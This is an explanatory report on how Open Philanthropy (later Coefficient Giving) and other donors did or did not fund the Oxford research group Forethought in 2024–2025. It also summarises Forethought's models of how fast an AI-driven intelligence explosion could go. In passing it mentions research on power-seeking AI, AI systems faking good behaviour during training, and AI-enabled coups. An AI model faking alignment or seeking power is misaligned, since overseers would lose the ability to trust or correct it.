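# Open Philanthropy and the funding of Forethought, 2024–2025

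## The two organisations called Forethought and how Open Philanthropy grants are paid

By the end of 2025, Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic adviser and funder, had endorsed Forethought, an Oxford research group that studies how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI. There is no known direct grant from Open Philanthropy to the group in 2024 or 2025.

People have understandable reasons to assume that the new Forethought received an Open Philanthropy grant. An older foundation with nearly the same name received one in 2023, and the new group took over that foundation's administrative base. One of the new group's founners came from Open Philanthropy's research staff. In an "Open Philanthropy grant", Open Philanthropy usually chooses the recipient and another organisation pays. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, partly to signal that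 it now works with many donors and partly because journalists kept mistaking it for a branch of OpenAI, so records of the same relationship use two names.

### The new group and the old foundation

Forethought began work in mid-2024 and introduced itself to the public on 11 March 2025 in *Forethought a new AI macrostrategy group*. Its four cofounders are Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Dalton directs Forethought and Sidhu-Brar runs its operations. MacAskill is a moral philosopher and a former associate professor at Oxford. According to Forethought's *William MacAskill*, he also cofounded several of the main institutions of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. One of them is the Centre for Effective Altruism, where, according to The Org's *Max Dalton*, Dalton was executive director.

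Forethought describes its work as macrostrategy, meaning research on which large-scale questions and actions matter most for humanity's long-run future. Its founders thought that AI might be doing most AI research and development within two to eight years, and that technology might then advance very fast. Many people were already working on how to keep AI systems under control, so the founders wanted to study neglected problems: new weapons of mass destruction, automated armies, the rights of digital minds, and AI-assisted dictatorship. They also wanted to ask what a really good future would look like, beyond avoiding catastrophe. They planned to stay small, to write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and to let senior researchers choose their own topics. Forethought's *About us* gives its legal form as a non-profit company in Oxford.

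This way of working affects who can fund Forethought, because many institutional funders prefer a defined project. A donor to Forethought mostly pays for a team's judgement about what to study next. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, the director called the group a high-variance bet and wrote that he was looking for "fairly unrestricted support" and that the research focus might change over time.

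The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research was a different organisation, which MacAskill founded in 2018 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism and which closed in 2024, according to *Forethought Foundation*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. It worked closely with the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, ran fellowship programmes, and promoted academic research on how to use resources to improve the world as much as possible, especially over the long run. At one point it was to share an office with the Global Priorities Institute, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for existential risk research. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for the office, totalling $776,271, to the university and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

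When a reader asked at the launch whether the foundation still operated, the new team answered that in most relevant senses it did not. Its fellowships and public presence had ended. The founders built the new group out of the old one to start operating quickly, and what carried over was mainly legal and administrative. They kept the name because they considered some 500 others and liked none better, and they apologised for the confusion. Some people now write "Forethought Research" to distinguish the two.

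So a grant to the foundation is not early support for the new group, even though a search for "Forethought" will turn it up. Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research* describes the 2023 grant as funding for academic work on global priorities. Some unspent money could conceivably have passed to the new group with the administrative base, but the founders mention none in their account of the handover.

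### The link through staff

The easiest connection to document between Forethought and Open Philanthropy is through people. Open Philanthropy's former Worldview Investigations team wrote long reports on the big questions behind its giving, especially when very capable AI might arrive. Forethought's founders named that team and the Future of Humanity Institute as their two models. Neither still exists, and Open Philanthropy appears to have merged the team into a group that sets priorities among global catastrophic risks. Forethought's *Donate* lists the team among the institutions whose disappearance left a gap. In a testimonial in the same appeal, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, calls Forethought "basically a spiritual successor" to both the team and the institute.

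Davidson is the direct link between Open Philanthropy and Forethought. He joined Open Philanthropy in January 2020. It described his job as assessing arguments that transformative AI might come relatively soon, which helped determine how much capital to allocate to AI risk relative to other areas. At Forethought, he works on closely related questions for a wider audience.

Forethought's *Tom Davidson* lists a period as a research scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute as well as his Open Philanthropy post. The dates of his move to Forethought are slightly inconsistent. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger included Davidson among the long-serving staff who left in 2025. But Forethought started in mid-2024 and presented him as a cofounder in March 2025. He may have kept some position at Open Philanthropy during Forethought's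 first months, or Berger may have been imprecise about the year.

Joe Carlsmith's tie to Forethought is weaker. He has praised it warmly in its fundraising material, but he is not on its team list. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Joe Carlsmith*, and wrote there about power-seeking AI and AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training. He too left in 2025, and Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* lists the AI company Anthropic as his current employer.

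Lukas Finnveden co-wrote the group's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Davidson and Rose Hadshar. In spring 2025 his forum profile, *Lukas Finnveden*, listed him as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy and said his views were his own. Forethought's page, also titled *Lukas Finnveden*, calls him a research affiliate and lists Open Philanthropy as his employer. That employer is now out of date. Forethought's podcast episode *Why make deals with misaligned AIs* introduces him as a research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Co-writing the report and being an affiliate do not make him Forethought staff, and neither does his place in the group's research catalogue, which includes pieces he wrote in October 2022 and January 2024, before the new group existed.

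Finnveden was on Open Philanthropy's payroll when the prominent Forethought report he co-wrote came out. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind the Good Ventures foundation, cover Open Philanthropy's operating costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. If Finnveden worked on the report during his paid hours, their money paid for some of that work. That would be real support, though no grants database would record it.

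Berger was sorry to lose these researchers but thought it a good sign that organisations like Forethought and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, could give their work "an excellent home". He added that Coefficient Giving could support such work "in some cases". He was speaking about work across the whole field and named no recipient, so his remark is poor evidence of a grant to Forethought.

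### From an investigation to a payment

Open Philanthropy is a cluster of affiliated organisations. A limited liability company employs the people who investigate and recommend grants, but it generally does not pay those grants itself. Good Ventures pays most of them. The payer can also be a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor proposes gifts) or one of two affiliated bodies that Open Philanthropy set up to pay grants.

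Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy are closely connected. Good Ventures has no full-time staff, does not accept unsolicited requests, and relies on research by Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Tuna chairs the board of the Open Philanthropy company, and Moskovitz sits on it. In 2023 Good Ventures paid $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and about $4 million in areas Good Ventures chose itself.

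Open Philanthropy described its grant process in early 2025. The process usually began with a phone call of about an hour, since Open Philanthropy seldom used standard applications. An investigator then worked with the potential grantee on the planned activities, the budget and the likely difficulties. This typically took one to three months, though a small grant to a familiar organisation could take a week and a complicated one nine months or more. If the investigator thought the case was strong, they wrote it up for senior leadership, who often decided within two weeks whether to give conditional approval.

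At that point Open Philanthropy had made its decision, but nobody was yet obliged to pay. Its grants team collected the practical details and sent a formal recommendation to a funding partner, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Before any money was paid, the partner carried out legal checks and made its own decision. After payment, the investigator checked in with the grantee, commonly every six months. A renewal required a new investigation.

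The process has changed little since. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* adds an optional first stage, in which the investigator sends senior staff a short note before starting the full investigation, and raises the time a grantee should expect to spend on the investigation from 2–10 hours to about 20. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for non-university non-profits in the United States and 40 days for those abroad.

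By early 2025 Open Philanthropy had formally recommended more than 3,500 grants, and over 99.5% of them had gone through. Most of the exceptions were cancellations that the grantee had asked for. This rate counts only proposals that had reached the last stage, so it does not show how often Good Ventures agrees to fund what Open Philanthropy favours. An investigator has little reason to take a proposal that far if the intended funder has indicated that it is not interested, so a funder's reluctance can end a grant in early conversations without lowering the rate. This may have happened with Forethought, whose director has written that Good Ventures did not see the group as a fit for its preferences, though he did not say how far any proposal had got.

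The last step is publication. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* commits it to publishing almost all grants, with exceptions where publication could endanger people working under hostile governments or help political opponents prepare, or where a grantee wants privacy. Open Philanthropy could also delay a page until the grantee had made its own announcement, or while staff worked through a backlog. Since mid-2025, short database entries have replaced most of the written summaries. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that grants are usually published a few months after they are made. Grants that Good Ventures pays on Open Philanthropy's recommendation generally also appear in Good Ventures' own database.

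Given these intervals, an entry for any grant made in 2024 or 2025 has had ample time to appear by December 2026, so a missing entry is some evidence that there was no grant. For example, if Open Philanthropy had approved a grant to Forethought in June 2025, the money would have arrived by August at the median pace for a foreign non-profit, and an entry would probably have followed around the turn of the year. An unpublished grant remains possible. But Forethought puts its research online and openly asks for donations, and of the stated reasons for secrecy, only a private request for confidentiality seems at all likely to apply.

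### Donors other than Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy also advises donors who have no formal connection with Good Ventures. It told applicants in a call for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, that the money might come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Applicants could say whether it could share their materials. The eligible subjects included strategic analysis of how fast AI might develop, which is close to what Forethought does. But the call set a higher bar for unrestricted support than for specific projects and discouraged plans for new organisations with broad aims.

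The other donors behave quite differently from a funding partner at the end of the formal process. They are independent, have their own preferences and restrictions, and turn down most of Open Philanthropy's suggestions. Together, those suggestions still often get an organisation funded. By around the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy's AI governance team was trying to stop saying that "Open Philanthropy is funding" something, because the phrase did not distinguish a recommendation that Good Ventures would almost certainly fund from one that depended on another donor's interest.

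Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. More than $200 million of that, about a fifth, came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the 2024 amount. Total giving rose by over half in the same year, so their share in 2024 was probably nearer 15%. Good Ventures still supplied most of the money, and its refusal remained a serious problem for any organisation that hoped for a large grant, but it no longer ruled out funding through Coefficient Giving.

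An endorsement belongs to this second route. It is a favourable evaluation that Open Philanthropy shares with other donors, and it commits no money by itself. Forethought reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to large donors, had both evaluated it and were recommending it to people in their networks. A donor who acts on such a recommendation may give to Forethought directly. That gift need not appear in Open Philanthropy's or Good Ventures' database, even if Open Philanthropy's endorsement was the reason for it.

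## What the grants database lists and who paid for Forethought

Open Philanthropy's database has only one known entry for anything called Forethought, the 2023 grant to the older foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended £278,488 (about $348,993 at the time) as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures lists the same grant in its own database as *Forethought Foundation*. There is no known entry for the new group from 2024, 2025 or 2026.

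It seems unlikely that a grant to Forethought would be listed under another organisation's name. This can happen because many small projects receive money through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds funds for them. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a separate receiving charity for dozens of its grantees, and lists Forethought Research as its own. An Open Philanthropy grant would probably also have gone to it directly.

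Gifts that other donors made on Open Philanthropy's advice might not appear in the database. They could have come through the charity Giving What We Can, which processes donations to Forethought, or through Every.org, the platform Forethought prefers for American gifts above $100,000.

### Known income

When Forethought introduced itself in March 2025, it had enough money to continue at its existing size until about March 2026. All of it came from two wealthy donors whom the founders did not name. The founders wanted another $1–2 million to hire researchers, have two years of funding, and depend less on those two donors.

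Forethought raised considerably more than that. In an appeal posted around the end of 2025 on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, it reported income of $5.2 million over the previous 12 months and described the sources only as a mixture of private donors and institutions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the only institution publicly known to have supported Forethought in 2025. It organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators estimated how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator, and software turned the estimates into proposed grants, which he could adjust. Forethought was awarded $103,000 for general support, including a $40,000 "speculation grant" made before the round finished.

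This was a small part of a round that recommended $34.33 million. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, got about $2 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also used the evaluators' estimates to calculate how it would have distributed more money, and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). By those calculations, Forethought would have received another $80,000 if the round had been $5 million larger, or another $170,000 if it had been $15 million larger. Even the larger amount would have brought Forethought's total only to $273,000. These figures are suggestions, and nobody is known to have acted on them.

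The best-documented gifts came in February 2026. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $365,000 for Forethought from five "regrantors", people who each get a budget from Manifund to spend on projects they choose. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave $200,000. The AI safety researcher Ethan Perez gave $100,000, Alexandra Bates $50,000, Lauren Mangla $10,000 and Ryan Kidd $5,000. Forethought received more than any other project in that funding cycle, about 18% of the $2 million the regrantors distributed.

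Nanda's grant is the clearest known case in which Open Philanthropy's good opinion helped bring Forethought money. He had asked Forethought to apply. In explaining the grant, he admitted that he had not engaged much with Forethought's research and was relying partly on people he respected. Other grantmakers had led him to think that large donors were unlikely to fill the funding gap, but both Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy spoke well of the group when he asked them. He also had other reasons, including the apparent influence of Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups.

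| Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed wealthy donors | Undisclosed; enough to reach about March 2026 | Before the March 2025 launch |
| All private donors and institutions | $5.2 million | The 12 months before the late-2025 appeal |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $103,000 recommended | 2025 |
| Five Manifund regrantors | $365,000 | February 2026 |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. The $5.2 million probably includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money and may include some from the original two donors. If it includes the whole $103,000, that is about 2% of the $5.2 million, and the other 98% came from donors whose individual amounts Forethought has not published.

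### The unnamed donors

One reader objected at the launch, asking why a group that valued transparency did not name its two donors, especially in a field so full of conflicts of interest. The founders answered other questions in the same discussion, but there is no known reply to this one.

The question was reasonable because Forethought studies how the leaders of AI companies might seize power, and it advises staff at some of those companies. A reader would want to know if a major donor's fortune depended on one of those companies, and has no way to check. Charities often let donors stay anonymous, though, and nothing suggests that these two donors influenced the research.

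Because the donors are anonymous, Open Philanthropy's role is also somewhat uncertain. Its staff could have told either donor about Forethought. The donors are less likely to have been Tuna and Moskovitz themselves. In a disclaimer, MacAskill wrote that he does not know either of them well, listed the projects of his that Good Ventures had supported, and said that Forethought was not among them. If the couple had paid for Forethought privately, it would have been odd for him to leave that out.

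### The 2026 budget

In November 2025 Forethought published two possible budgets for 2026. The baseline was $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, and the expansion budget was $5.1 million for 16.02. Both come to just under $320,000 per full-time position, including pay, programme costs and overheads. The extra million would pay for about three positions, and Forethought expected to hire at least three researchers from a hiring round already under way.

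Forethought already had enough money to run on its baseline budget until mid-December 2026, which implies it had roughly $3.9 million in hand or promised for the year. It asked for $2.4 million to maintain the baseline until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand over the same period. The second request is $1.5 million higher because it includes the additional $1 million for 2026 and a higher rate of spending in the first half of 2027.

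Forethought had enough money for about a year and was appealing for funds to grow. Nanda thought his grant would make the group more comfortable about growing quickly, and he did not consider the grant critical to Forethought's survival.

The 2023 grant equals about 8.5% of the baseline budget, or roughly one month's spending. Even if the old foundation had passed all of it on to the new group, which nobody has suggested, it would explain little about how the new group paid its staff.

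The Manifund grants are the only known income from 2026. They would also cover about a month, which alone would have extended Forethought's runway from mid-December 2026 to mid-January 2027. Other donors probably gave too, since Dalton had hoped that existing supporters might increase their gifts, but no public total for the appeal is known.

### Why the endorsements did not bring Good Ventures money

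Zach Freitas-Groff, an AI programme officer at Longview, wrote in a testimonial for Forethought that he was "excited to recommend" the group, and praised its attention to good outcomes beyond human survival. Open Philanthropy's endorsement is harder to examine, because the evidence for it consists of Forethought's own statements and Nanda's report of what he heard when he asked. Carlsmith also praised Forethought, but he had left Open Philanthropy by then.

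Dalton gave a practical reason why two endorsements had not closed Forethought's funding gap. Its work is unusual, so it raises most of its money from private donors who already share its outlook, and they do not give enough to easily cover its needs. Good Ventures gives on a large enough scale, but a decision it made at about the time Forethought was starting has kept it from being a funder.

In *An update from Good Ventures*, published on 14 June 2024, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's main funder was narrowing its giving. Good Ventures was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It had paid $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023, and at that level the cuts came to less than about $29 million a year. Forethought had no existing grant to lose, so the reluctance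 to enter new causes probably mattered more to it than the cuts did.

Good Ventures said the main reason was its leaders' limited time. It had added many causes in a couple of years, each of which took effort to understand, and it wanted to concentrate on work that its leaders felt "more bought in" to. It stressed that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and accepted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities. Berger said his staff would now need a stronger case before recommending grants that used up Good Ventures' attention, and that they would look harder for other donors. He gave research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration as an example of what Good Ventures would not fund. The rights of digital minds later appeared on Forethought's agenda.

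Moskovitz explained further in the discussion that followed. He said that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer for him than money, and that he felt responsible for whatever his money supported, whoever had chosen it. He gave the example of a group that he and Tuna had funded in 2019 for unrelated work, which later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Many people in the city then treated the couple as the district attorney's backers, although Moskovitz had not voted for him. He had once suggested paying an independent body to make the more unusual grants, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible.

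Several readers concluded from this that Moskovitz was afraid of bad publicity, a summary he objected to more than once. Part of the problem was that he lacked conviction about some of the work. He had thought for a long time about insect welfare, for instance, and still was not persuaded that it deserved money ahead of chickens or pigs. He preferred to leave such work to a donor who believed in it. The cuts fell on areas that he had little conviction about and that were likely to cause trouble.

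Moskovitz also wrote that he had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He had stopped deferring to it in areas where he had doubts of his own, which helps explain how Open Philanthropy could favour a group without Good Ventures paying for it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, thought the policy was a serious mistake. He argued that unusual research, including macrostrategy, had drawn donors such as Tallinn into the field, so cutting its funding would eventually reduce the money available for everything else. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that those donors would otherwise have stayed away. Tallinn later supported Forethought with $103,000, which fits Habryka's account, but the sum is too small to be strong evidence for it.

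The most direct statement about Forethought comes from MacAskill, in *William_MacAskill’s Quick takes*, an undated post he wrote after Good Ventures narrowed its focus. He said that Good Ventures had not funded Forethought and, because of the narrower focus, was unlikely to do so "at least for the time being". As a cofounder of Forethought, he was well placed to know. He does not seem to have been airing a grievance, because he wrote the post to praise Good Ventures, the major funder of four other projects he had cofounded. His only stated criticism was that he probably disagreed with the narrower focus.

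On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider funding work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some smaller areas such as macrostrategy and futurism. For the time being, it would judge these proposals case by case. Open Philanthropy played down the change because it was by then directing more money from other donors. But the list closely matched Forethought's work, and a reader that October might well have expected a grant to follow.

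As far as is known, no Good Ventures money went to Forethought. During the November appeal, someone asked Dalton why Forethought could not get the money from Good Ventures when Coefficient Giving was recommending it to others. He replied that Coefficient Giving was still keen to recommend Forethought, but had "recently confirmed" with Good Ventures that the group did not fit its specific preferences at the moment. If Good Ventures confirmed this after 1 October, it turned Forethought down under the looser policy, and the 2024 narrowing cannot be the whole explanation.

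Nanda wrote in a comment around the same time that Open Philanthropy could not give to Forethought directly, for reasons he did not think particularly important. He may have meant a separate obstacle, but he was more likely describing the same refusal by Good Ventures.

Neither Good Ventures nor Moskovitz appears to have published a reason specific to Forethought, and Dalton said he could not speak for them. Judging from Moskovitz's general remarks, the reason may be that he feels answerable for everything he funds. Forethought wants fairly unrestricted money for research whose subjects may change and will sometimes sound strange to outsiders, so a funder would be agreeing to defend work that has not yet been chosen.

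Moskovitz's preferences do allow for some unconventional AI organisations. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that he donated $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, which Habryka had named in the 2024 argument. There is no known gift from him to Forethought.

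## Research on how fast an intelligence explosion could go

Much of Forethought's research concerns the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. Forethought published two papers on it in March 2025. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse asked how it would affect technology in general. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson asked whether it could happen even if AI companies stopped adding computer chips.

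Open Philanthropy funded at least one paper that Forethought published, by Eth and Davidson. They thank Open Philanthropy for the funding but don't give the amount, date or recipient. Davidson had discussed the same idea in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, so the project may be older than Forethought. The money may have gone to Eth or come through Davidson's salary, so the funding doesn't establish that Open Philanthropy made a grant to Forethought.

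### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could match the contribution of all AI systems in operation. They estimate its growth from two trends.

The first is efficiency. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together these trends amount to more than tenfold growth a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about as fast, and prices have fallen at roughly that rate. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about four cents per million.

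The second trend is the supply of chips for running models, which grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 10 by 2.5 gives 25, so companies could run 25 times as many AI researchers each year. This figure leaves out any gain from making the researchers smarter.

Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. A 25-fold annual increase in AI research effort is growth of 2,400%, or at least 600 times as fast. Something very small can grow this quickly for years without mattering, so the growth rate becomes important at parity, when AI contributes as much research as all humans do. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one.

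They then ask how much extra research a century of progress in a decade would take. Ten times the researchers would not be enough, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and because the easy discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for duplicated work and −2.4 for the growing difficulty of new discoveries. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. To make it improve ten times as fast, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the growing difficulty. Over a decade, research effort must therefore increase about 620-fold (21.5 × 1.4^10).

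Even their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. In it, training runs have stopped getting bigger by the time of parity, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, which is about ten-million-fold in a decade. Under the formula, that amounts to more than 300 years of progress. In their aggressive scenario, research effort grows 25-fold a year.

The obvious weakness is that research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could carry much of the progress, and that huge amounts of thinking would make each physical experiment far more informative. As an allowance for physical delays, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of 1,000. (One passage gives the scenario's increase as ten billion, but fivefold growth for ten years produces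 about ten million.)

A footnote crediting Phil Trammell contains a more serious challenge. Some research steps must be done in sequence, so beyond a certain point extra researchers have almost nothing useful to do. Under a formula that reflects this, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes technology grow by 19.6% a year. That exceeds the target of about 15%, but the calculation ignores the growing difficulty of discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear under this formula, though they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Anthropic has since made a related point about physical delays. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it said that even self-improving AI could not learn what a drug does over decades of use.

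MacAskill and Moorhouse think the pace matters because a fast intelligence explosion would leave governments very little time to deal with problems such as new weapons and the rights of digital minds.

### The software feedback loop

Eth and Davidson imagine a scenario in which AI can do every task in AI research but the supply of chips stays fixed. Only the software can improve, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

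They illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

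The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software has "doubled" when the same chips can run twice as many AIs, or when the AIs have improved in a way that is as useful for research as doubling their number.

Each doubling of software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). It therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous doubling, but twice as many AIs are available to do it, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2. When r is 1, this factor is 1 and software improves at a steady exponential rate. Successive doublings get faster when r is above 1 and slower when r is below 1.

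If the first doubling of software takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, because 2^(1/0.7) is 2.69 and half of that is 1.35. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months. Its improvement keeps slowing after that.

If r is 3, each doubling takes 0.63 (1.26 ÷ 2) times as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If this pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would occur in under three months, so r must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above human ability.

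Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that the capacity of leading AI systems was already growing about 64-fold a year, from new chips and better software combined. Even in the slow case, with r at 0.7, a company could make broadly similar progress for a year without adding any chips, once its AI could do all of its research.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past human work by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Most of Eth and Davidson's figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

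| Field | Central estimate of r | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) | Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Solvers for Boolean logic problems | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Eth and Davidson |

Image recognition is the most relevant field, because it relies on the same kind of neural networks as current AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI compared that rate with the number of people publishing papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its preliminary work suggests that r is at least as high for language models.

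The estimate for algorithms in general is much cruder. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so the estimate is 28 divided by 7, or 4.

Eth and Davidson raise these figures to about 1 to 4, because the figures leave out most gains in capability and most improvements made after a model's main training. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because their scenario has no new chips. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene.

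### How large the explosion could be

In August 2025 Forethought published a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. Progress here is measured in years at the recent overall pace. They attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of progress means six years of software improvement at its recent rate.

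Their simulation draws its inputs at random from ranges they chose. When AI first takes over all research, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Software can then improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent progress before it reaches its limits.

A fourth input makes progress accelerate more gradually than in the earlier paper. Davidson and Houlden assume that suddenly having twice as many AI researchers would speed up progress by only about 23%, because of duplicated work and limited computing power. With r at 3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, compared with 63% in Eth and Davidson's example.

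The median of 1.2 comes from several judgement calls. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements after training. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of computing power for experiments is fixed, and to 1.7 because there is no new, larger hardware to design algorithms for. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because people will already have found easy improvements by 2030.

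Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden's separate estimate excluding capability gains is between 1 and 2, but it skips the three reductions for fixed hardware and worsening returns. Their forecast of an acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much making AI researchers smarter helps compared with adding more of the same ability. Their evidence on that comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

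The limits of software are even less certain. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one author agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

### Objections to the model

The most important objection is that software progress may depend on more computing power for experiments. Researchers were getting more and more chips while past progress took place, and the chips may account for much of it. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to catch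 mistakes before running an experiment and to stop it as soon as the result is clear.

These replies are reasonable but don't settle the question. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that small experiments may become uninformative as the best systems grow more capable. Davidson and Houlden also use a formula in which extra thinking can always compensate for a shortage of chips, though with diminishing returns. If at some point it can't, progress will stall no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

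Training new models also often takes months. Eth and Davidson argue that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. They think training time is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it.

Another objection is that the estimates of r are too wide to support a forecast. Even the best one, for image recognition, runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so progress could either accelerate (r above 1) or slow down (r below 1). Eth and Davidson accept this, but point out that the true value could as easily be higher than their best guess as lower. Davidson and Houlden's later work does not narrow the range. Their 60% chance that progress would initially accelerate follows almost directly from the range they chose for r, about 58% of which lies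 above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use.

Headcount is also a poor measure of research effort. If a growing field attracts less able people, effort grows more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimate. If better tools make each researcher more productive, the true r is lower. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researcher quality may have changed and that this widens the uncertainty beyond Epoch AI's range. For algorithms in general, they checked three measures of the workforce that each grew about 7% a year, but all three count people or degrees.

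MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication in research comes from a decline in average ability as the workforce grew. Adding copies of an AI would not lower average ability, so it might help more than adding people has.

### Evidence from 2026

Both March 2025 papers treated AI doing a large share of research as something that had yet to happen. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rapid rise is probably more informative than the exact share.

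Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, also describes fast progress on an outside benchmark that tests whether AI can reproduce published research from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially solved the benchmark 15 months later.

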